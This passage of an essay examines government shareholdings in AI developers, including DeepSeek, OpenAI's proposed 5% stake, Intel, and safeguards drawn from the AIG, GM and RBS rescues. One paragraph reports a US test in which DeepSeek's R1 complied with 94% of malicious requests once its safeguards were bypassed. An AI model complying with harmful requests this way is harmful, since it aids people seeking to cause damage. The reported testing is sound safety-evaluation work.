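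Most of the public argument, however, was about nuclear weapons, because the committee would let the fund buy shares in companies that make them for Norway's allies. The Red Cross called this a life-threatening signal, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Sterke reaksjoner på foreslåtte etiske endringer i oljefondet* (2026). *Oil Fund ethics review stirs up a storm* (Norway's News in English, 2026) reported that the Greens and the Socialist Left attacked the report, the Progress Party welcomed more freedom for the fund, and the Conservatives called it a good starting point. The Labour government needs the votes of the Greens and the Socialist Left to pass its budget, so it may have to give up part of the plan. It will consult the public before putting a proposal to parliament, and until then the interim rules apply.

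## Governments that both oversee and own AI developers

Norway's oil fund can vote against the directors of an American technology company, but Norway can't make the company hold back a model. The Chinese and American governments have far more power over the developers in their own countries, and in 2026 both also had a chance to become shareholders. A Chinese state fund took voting shares in DeepSeek. OpenAI discussed giving the US government 5% of its stock, and news of the talks broke while officials were limiting the release of the company's newest model. A government that both oversees a developer and owns part of it might be more lenient because it shares in the company's success. It might also use what it learns as a shareholder to supervise the company better.

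### DeepSeek's one voting outsider

DeepSeek, a developer in Hangzhou whose R1 model made it famous in early 2025, took no outside money until 2026. It then raised more than 50 billion yuan, about $7.4 billion, at a valuation above $50 billion, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time*. Most investors had to put their money into a partnership that the founder, Liang Wenfeng, manages. These investors have no voting rights and can't sell for five years. Only China's state-backed AI investment fund invested in DeepSeek directly and kept its voting rights.

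The state fund's stake is probably small. Liang put in about 20 billion yuan, so the other investors, including Tencent and the battery maker CATL, supplied roughly 30 billion, which would buy about 9% of the company at that valuation. The fund owns only part of that 9%. It can't outvote Liang unless it negotiated special rights.

Even so, the structure is unusual. Tencent might object to a costly delay, or to a reckless release that damaged its investment, but it has no vote. If safety and speed conflict at DeepSeek, Liang and the state will be the only shareholders with a formal say. Liang told investors that he puts basic research and the pursuit of human-level AI ahead of short-term profit. This removes short-term profit as a reason to hurry, but he still has the ambition to reach human-level AI first.

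### Influence without control in China

Chinese state bodies can have considerable influence with a small holding. Cheng and Lim (2025), in *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China’s AI Development Path*, examined 15 companies that the government had named "AI National Champions", including Baidu, Tencent and Huawei. State bodies owned an average of 6.17% of these companies in December 2024, and ten of the 15 had no state equity in the parent company.

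The speech-recognition company iFlytek shows how a minority holding can work. A subsidiary of the state-owned phone company China Mobile agreed to buy 15% of iFlytek, and held about 12% by 2021. As part of the deal, iFlytek set up a strategy committee that advises on research priorities and large investments and includes at least one director nominated by the subsidiary. At the insurer Ping An, the chairman of a state company that owns 5.29% of the insurer sits on a similar committee, and Ping An reported that it had adopted all its members' suggestions.

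Some state bodies hold even smaller stakes that carry greater powers. A "golden share" is typically about 1% of a company but can carry a veto over the choice of executives or the direction of investment. A fund controlled by the Cyberspace Administration of China has bought small stakes in subsidiaries of Tencent and Alibaba, often with access to the board. The Administration also regulates chatbots, so it is both part-owner and regulator.

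The agency bought its one per cent of a subsidiary for the power it brings. The stake is worth too little to create the conflict that worries American critics, in which a regulator is lenient for the sake of profit. The more realistic danger in China is that the shareholder and the regulator want the same thing from the company, so neither corrects the other. If both wanted a model released quickly, a board seat would only add to the pressure.

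Officials may be able to influence companies without owning shares in them. Cheng and Lim cite a study of China's 100 largest private companies in which only five founders or controlling owners had no formal ties to the party or state. They argue that companies adjust their plans to what they believe officials want, often without any instruction. Official goals include both world leadership in AI by 2030, set out in the national plan, and safety and human oversight, set out in a list of ethical norms. Local governments also relax some rules for companies in industries they consider strategic, though they mostly don't own these companies.

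Cheng and Lim see these arrangements as more collaborative than the usual picture of Chinese state control. Their evidence comes from company documents, contracts and regulations, and they say they didn't try to measure outcomes. It is therefore good evidence that Chinese state shareholders have a say in strategy, but it doesn't show whether any of them has asked for more safety testing.

### Why DeepSeek's test results can't settle it

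It is hard to judge the effect of state investment by comparing DeepSeek's safety testing before and after the state bought in, because the company's practice was already changing. When DeepSeek launched R1 in January 2025, it published the model's weights for anyone to download and wrote little about safety. That September, *Nature* published a revised, peer-reviewed account of R1 that included a safety evaluation. The evaluation rated the model alone as moderately safe, about level with an older OpenAI model, and safer once DeepSeek added a filter for risky requests.

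The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body, reported worse results the same month. An updated R1 complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get round its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models they tested. CAISI belongs to a rival government, so its findings call for some caution, but the gap is very large.

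In April 2026, before the investment, DeepSeek released V4, then the largest model with downloadable weights. Liang told investors that he would keep releasing models openly, so the state fund knew the company's release policy when it invested. Nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are published, so a shareholder who wants a dangerous ability removed has to say so before the release.

If DeepSeek published fuller safety reports after the investment, as supporters of state ownership hope, it would be hard to tell whether state ownership was the cause. The reports were already getting fuller before the investment, and money from any investor would let DeepSeek hire more testers. Stronger models also need more testing, and Chinese rules may tighten for every developer at once. Worse results would be equally hard to interpret, because a more capable model can do more damage with the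 same safeguards. DeepSeek's closest competitors do not offer a clean comparison either, because Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, also has state investors.

### The US government's Intel shares

The United States began with a chipmaker, taking 9.9% of Intel in August 2025 by converting grants into shares at $20.47 each, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. The shares cost $8.9 billion, according to NBC Palm Springs' *OpenAI Reportedly in Talks to Give Trump Administration 5% Stake* (2026), and Congress didn't have to approve new funding because most of the money came from the CHIPS Act of 2022.

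The government is formally a passive owner of Intel. Under the terms Intel announced, it has no board seat or special access to information, and it agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters. It also received a warrant, a right to buy more shares later at a fixed price. It can use the warrant only if Intel gives up majority ownership of its chip-making business.

In the deal, the government also gave up its rights to reclaim the $2.2 billion in CHIPS Act grants that Intel had already received, or to share in the profits from that money. Its stake is valuable, since Intel's shares had risen nearly 400% by July 2026, but as a shareholder it has less power to make Intel keep a promise than it had as a provider of grants.

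The passive terms haven't kept officials out of Intel's business either. *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, a Council on Foreign Relations podcast with Patterson and Mallaby, discusses a New York Times report that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had called other technology leaders, including Elon Musk and Apple's Tim Cook, and urged them to consider Intel when they needed chips. A cabinet secretary can use such calls to influence a company's business without voting the government's shares.

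Intel doesn't train leading AI models, so none of this affected AI safety directly. But the Commerce Department also houses CAISI and controls exports of sensitive technology. By the Council's count, Commerce made 17 of the roughly 30 equity deals the administration had announced since January 2025. If Commerce took shares in OpenAI on similar terms, the same department would own part of the developer, test its models and have the legal power to restrict them.

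### How OpenAI came to offer shares

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, first suggested a government stake to President Trump in early 2025, according to NOTUS's *Senior U.S. Officials Eye Government Shares in AI Giants*. Semafor's *Inside Altman's pitch on government AI stake* reported that he imagined a cross between Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil money and pays residents a dividend, and the new "Trump Accounts", investment accounts for children.

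A public version followed on 6 April 2026, when OpenAI published a policy paper that suggested a "public wealth fund" alongside ideas for the electric grid and the welfare system (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era*, 2026). The paper left open who would supply the fund's money.

The talks became public in early June, when NOTUS reported that officials and companies had discussed having developers voluntarily hand over shares, perhaps to pay every household a dividend. The same week, Senator Bernie Sanders announced his bill to take half of the largest AI companies. According to Fortune (2026), Trump told reporters that the public could become "a partner with the companies" and that he had spoken to all of them. A source told NOTUS that Anthropic was not discussing equity with the administration.

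Officials were also becoming more worried about what the newest models could do, especially in hacking. On 2 June Trump signed an order creating a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government up to 30 days' early access to a model. On 12 June the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the first American export controls on an AI model rather than on hardware. The controls covered foreign access, but Anthropic disabled both models for all users, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI launches most capable GPT model after delayed rollout* (2026).

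Two weeks later, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners (Axios, *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 25 June 2026). It was the first time the government had asked an American developer to restrict a model before its release. Access began with 20 partners, and Altman told staff that officials were approving it customer by customer, according to Quartz (2026). OpenAI agreed to the request but said it didn't want this to become the "long-term default" (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026).

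On 2 July, six days after the limited release, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. The stake would be worth $42.6 billion at OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion. Altman wanted every leading American developer to put 5% of its shares into a shared fund, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly offers the Trump administration a five percent stake*. The talks were still "conceptual".

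OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July, after CAISI had tested it further. That day Altman said the company had made "many changes" during talks with officials, but he did not list any. He also said that reports of the 5% offer contained "a lot of inaccuracies" (Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*).

### Was the offer meant to soften oversight?

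The timing of OpenAI's proposal for a government stake looks suspicious. The Financial Times wrote that OpenAI was trying to "clear political obstacles by securing financial buy-in" (quoted in Weiß 2026, *FT*). Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* reports that an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic called the proposal more of a "political move" than a real way to share the benefits. Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, said it showed that AI companies were afraid of regulation. He wanted the government to take a 50% stake, as Sanders does.

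But the delay to GPT-5.6 can't have prompted the idea, because Altman had already been pitching it for more than a year. In July the delay coincided with a newspaper report, whose timing depended on when somebody chose to talk to a journalist. OpenAI may still have pressed the idea harder once its release was in doubt, and it could have wanted political goodwill from the start. It also had other reasons to want the government as a shareholder. Mallaby thinks the company's finances were weaker than they looked, and that Altman wanted to signal before a stock-market listing that the government would help OpenAI win business, though his co-host, Patterson, was sceptical.

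The overlap in officials is better evidence of a conflict than the dates. Altman took the share proposal to Trump, Lutnick and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he discussed the release of GPT-5.6 with Lutnick, Bessent and other officials. Nobody has shown that either man traded favorable treatment of the release for the shares. But no rule required the two discussions to be kept separate, and an official who hoped to announce a $42.6 billion gift to the public would have had a reason to keep OpenAI happy.

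Nat Purser of Public Knowledge, a consumer group, shares the Cato Institute's worry that a government shareholder would enforce safety rules less strictly. A 5% stake would give the government only a weak financial reason to be lenient. Officials might be swayed more by the risk of embarrassment, particularly if households held the shares in their own accounts and could see the price fall on the day officials delayed a model.

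Altman's plan for a shared fund would remove the government's financial reason to favour OpenAI over Anthropic, but the government would then lose more money from a rule that slowed the whole industry.

### Did oversight continue anyway?

Officials restricted GPT-5.6 about three weeks after the share talks became public. They tested the model, vetted its first customers and, by Altman's account, got changes made. This is some evidence that offering shares doesn't lead to immediate leniency. It is weaker evidence about the effect of ownership, because the government held no OpenAI shares at the time and so had no investment to protect.

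The treatment of Anthropic provides a rough comparison.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Share talks with the government | None, according to NOTUS's source | Yes |
| Models | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
| When the government stepped in | After release | Before release |
| Method | Export-control order | Request, which OpenAI called voluntary |
| Who lost access | All users | Everybody except approved partners |
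| Length | About 19 days, from 12 June | 13 days, from 26 June |
| What the company did | Added cybersecurity safeguards | Made unspecified changes |

OpenAI fared better, as critics of state ownership would expect, but there are other good explanations. OpenAI had shown officials its model in advance and had been working with them since before Anthropic's models went offline. Delaying a product with few users is also easier than withdrawing one that many people rely on. And Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon. With only two companies to compare, nobody can tell whether, or how much, the share talks contributed.

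The government also denied having decided anything. Lutnick reportedly warned Altman not to release GPT-5.6 without approval, but a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release (*Scoop*, 2026). The official pointed to Trump's June order, which rules out compulsory licensing. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab had described the government's approach as a "backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, a former adviser to Trump on AI, complained that it had no consistent rules.

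Informal oversight makes favouritism easier to practise and harder to detect. If the law required CAISI to finish a fixed set of tests before release, a reporter could find out whether OpenAI had skipped one. When officials give private feedback on a list of customers, a lenient decision looks much like a well-founded one. Altman predicted that the process would go "much smoother" with OpenAI's next model. If it does, the reason could be that both sides have learned to test a model quickly or that officials have become more accommodating, and the public would have no way to tell which.

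### The other developers, and the new Congress

Altman's shared fund depended on his competitors joining, but Google, Meta and Anthropic had not indicated that they would when the 5% figure became public. Anthropic liked part of the idea, and Axios noted that it had proposed "universal pre-distributive capital accounts", which would give people investments, with priority for those whose jobs AI might disrupt. But a government can fund such accounts through taxes without owning a developer or voting its shares.

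The legal route was uncertain too. The government could take Intel shares because it was already giving Intel money under the CHIPS Act. It had no similar grant to convert at OpenAI, so a deal would probably need an act of Congress. A lawsuit challenged even the Intel purchase, on the grounds that only Congress can authorise the government to become part-owner of a listed company. A bill in the House of Representatives would have retrospectively approved the administration's existing investments.

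As of early December 2026, Democrats have won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027, so any law to accept OpenAI's shares would need their support as well as Trump's signature. That may help people who want a larger public stake or stricter terms. Altman has already discussed the idea with Sanders, but the 5% and 50% proposals are far apart, and many Democrats may want neither.

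Anthropic's stock-market listing on 19 November made a shared fund harder to set up. A private developer can negotiate a gift of shares with a fairly small group of investors, but a gift from a listed developer would dilute thousands of public shareholders, some of whom would probably sue. At Anthropic's offer price, 5% of the company was worth about $75 billion.

### Safeguards from earlier rescues

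If the US government takes shares in an AI developer, it will have precedents for safeguards. After the 2008 financial crisis, it owned about 92% of the insurer AIG and 60% of General Motors, and Britain owned most of the Royal Bank of Scotland. In each case, one part of the state held the shares while another regulated the company.

#### Shares without votes

Non-voting shares prevent a minister from using the shareholders' meeting to order the early release of an AI model. When the US Treasury invested in more than 700 banks from 2008, it mostly bought non-voting shares. It could appoint two directors only if a bank missed six dividend payments.

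This kept officials largely out of lending decisions but didn't make the banks careful. The economists Ran Duchin and Denis Sosyura found that banks that received the money then made riskier loans and bought riskier securities than similar banks that didn't. Much of the new risk was within categories that the capital rules treated alike, so the banks looked safer on the official measures. An AI developer that expected government support could similarly work hard on the dangers that CAISI tests for and neglect the rest.

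If the state gave up its votes, it could no longer block a dangerous decision as a shareholder and would have to do so as a regulator, which is a drawback for people who want a cautious owner. Intel's experience also suggests that holding non-voting or passive shares doesn't stop officials from promoting the company.

#### An independent holder

A separate body can hold the shares so that the officials who regulate a company don't also manage the investment. In 2009, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York appointed three trustees to vote a stake of almost 80% in AIG. Britain put its bank shares into a company called UK Financial Investments, with instructions to manage them commercially.

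The British arrangement didn't keep politicians from intervening. In January 2012 the chief executive of RBS, Stephen Hester, gave up a bonus of nearly £1 million after weeks of political pressure. But state ownership doesn't seem to have stopped regulators from enforcing the rules. In February 2013, when the government owned about four-fifths of RBS, the financial regulator fined the bank £87.5 million for its part in rigging interest rates. Japan's nuclear regulator was similarly strict with TEPCO after the state took control of the company.

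The evidence from GM is more worrying. The Treasury held the shares, while the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, was part of a different department. Some GM cars had an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, which cut the engine and disabled the airbags. NHTSA considered opening a formal investigation in 2007 but decided against it. It looked at the problem again in 2010, when the government was GM's largest shareholder, and still didn't open one. GM began its recall in February 2014, two months after the Treasury had sold its last shares. A compensation fund later linked the defect to 124 deaths.

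Ownership can't explain the 2007 decision, which came two years before the rescue. NHTSA's staff had misunderstood how the airbags worked, and GM had withheld information from them. Most likely, a regulator with too little expertise made the same mistake under both kinds of ownership. The case is still evidence against the idea that a public shareholder notices dangers, since owning 60% of GM didn't help the government find a fault that some of the company's engineers had known about for years.

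The US government's stake in GM also raised doubts about whether its regulator treated GM's competitors fairly. In 2010 NHTSA fined Toyota $16.4 million for being slow to report faulty accelerator pedals, and some critics suspected the government of helping GM. Toyota later admitted misleading the public about safety, so the fine had a sound basis. If the government owned part of OpenAI and then restricted a model from Anthropic, it would face the same suspicion, even if the tests justified the restriction. Publishing its criteria for restricting models would help the government respond to that suspicion.

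#### Recusal

Recusal rules require an official with a conflict of interest to leave a decision to somebody else. They work best for personal conflicts. Henry Paulson, who had run Goldman Sachs before he became Treasury Secretary, had promised to stay out of matters involving the bank. In September 2008, with the financial system close to collapse, he obtained a waiver to deal with Goldman. The waiver may have been sensible, but it shows that a government can set a recusal rule aside in an emergency, and a dangerous AI model might well cause such an emergency.

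Recusal also works poorly when a whole department has the conflict of interest. Lutnick could stay out of decisions on OpenAI's models, but CAISI's staff would still work for a department that had an interest in OpenAI's share price. Congress could fix this by keeping the shares out of Commerce or by moving CAISI elsewhere.

#### Exit dates

A government that must sell by a set date has less time to become attached to a company. In December 2012 the US Treasury announced that it would sell its GM shares within 12 to 15 months. It finished in a year, although it lost more than $10 billion on the investment. Britain set no such deadline for RBS and didn't sell its last shares until May 2025, almost 17 years after the rescue.

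A deadline for selling can give the owner a stronger reason to avoid bad news as the sale approaches. There is no evidence that the Treasury knew about GM's faulty ignition switches when it sold its shares, but a government preparing to sell shares in an AI developer might prefer a worrying test result to arrive after the sale. Selling gradually would reduce that incentive.

The current administration has given little thought to exiting its investments, according to Jonathan Hillman, who tracks them at the Council on Foreign Relations. He suggested putting the holdings into a fund that has some protection from politics and could sell a few shares at a time. An exit date makes little sense for OpenAI's proposal, because a fund that is supposed to pay Americans an income from AI has to keep most of its assets. Alaska's fund, which began in 1976, took six years to pay its first dividend. The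 government would remain a shareholder for as long as it regulated the industry, so it would need both published rules for testing the models and a separate body to hold the shares.
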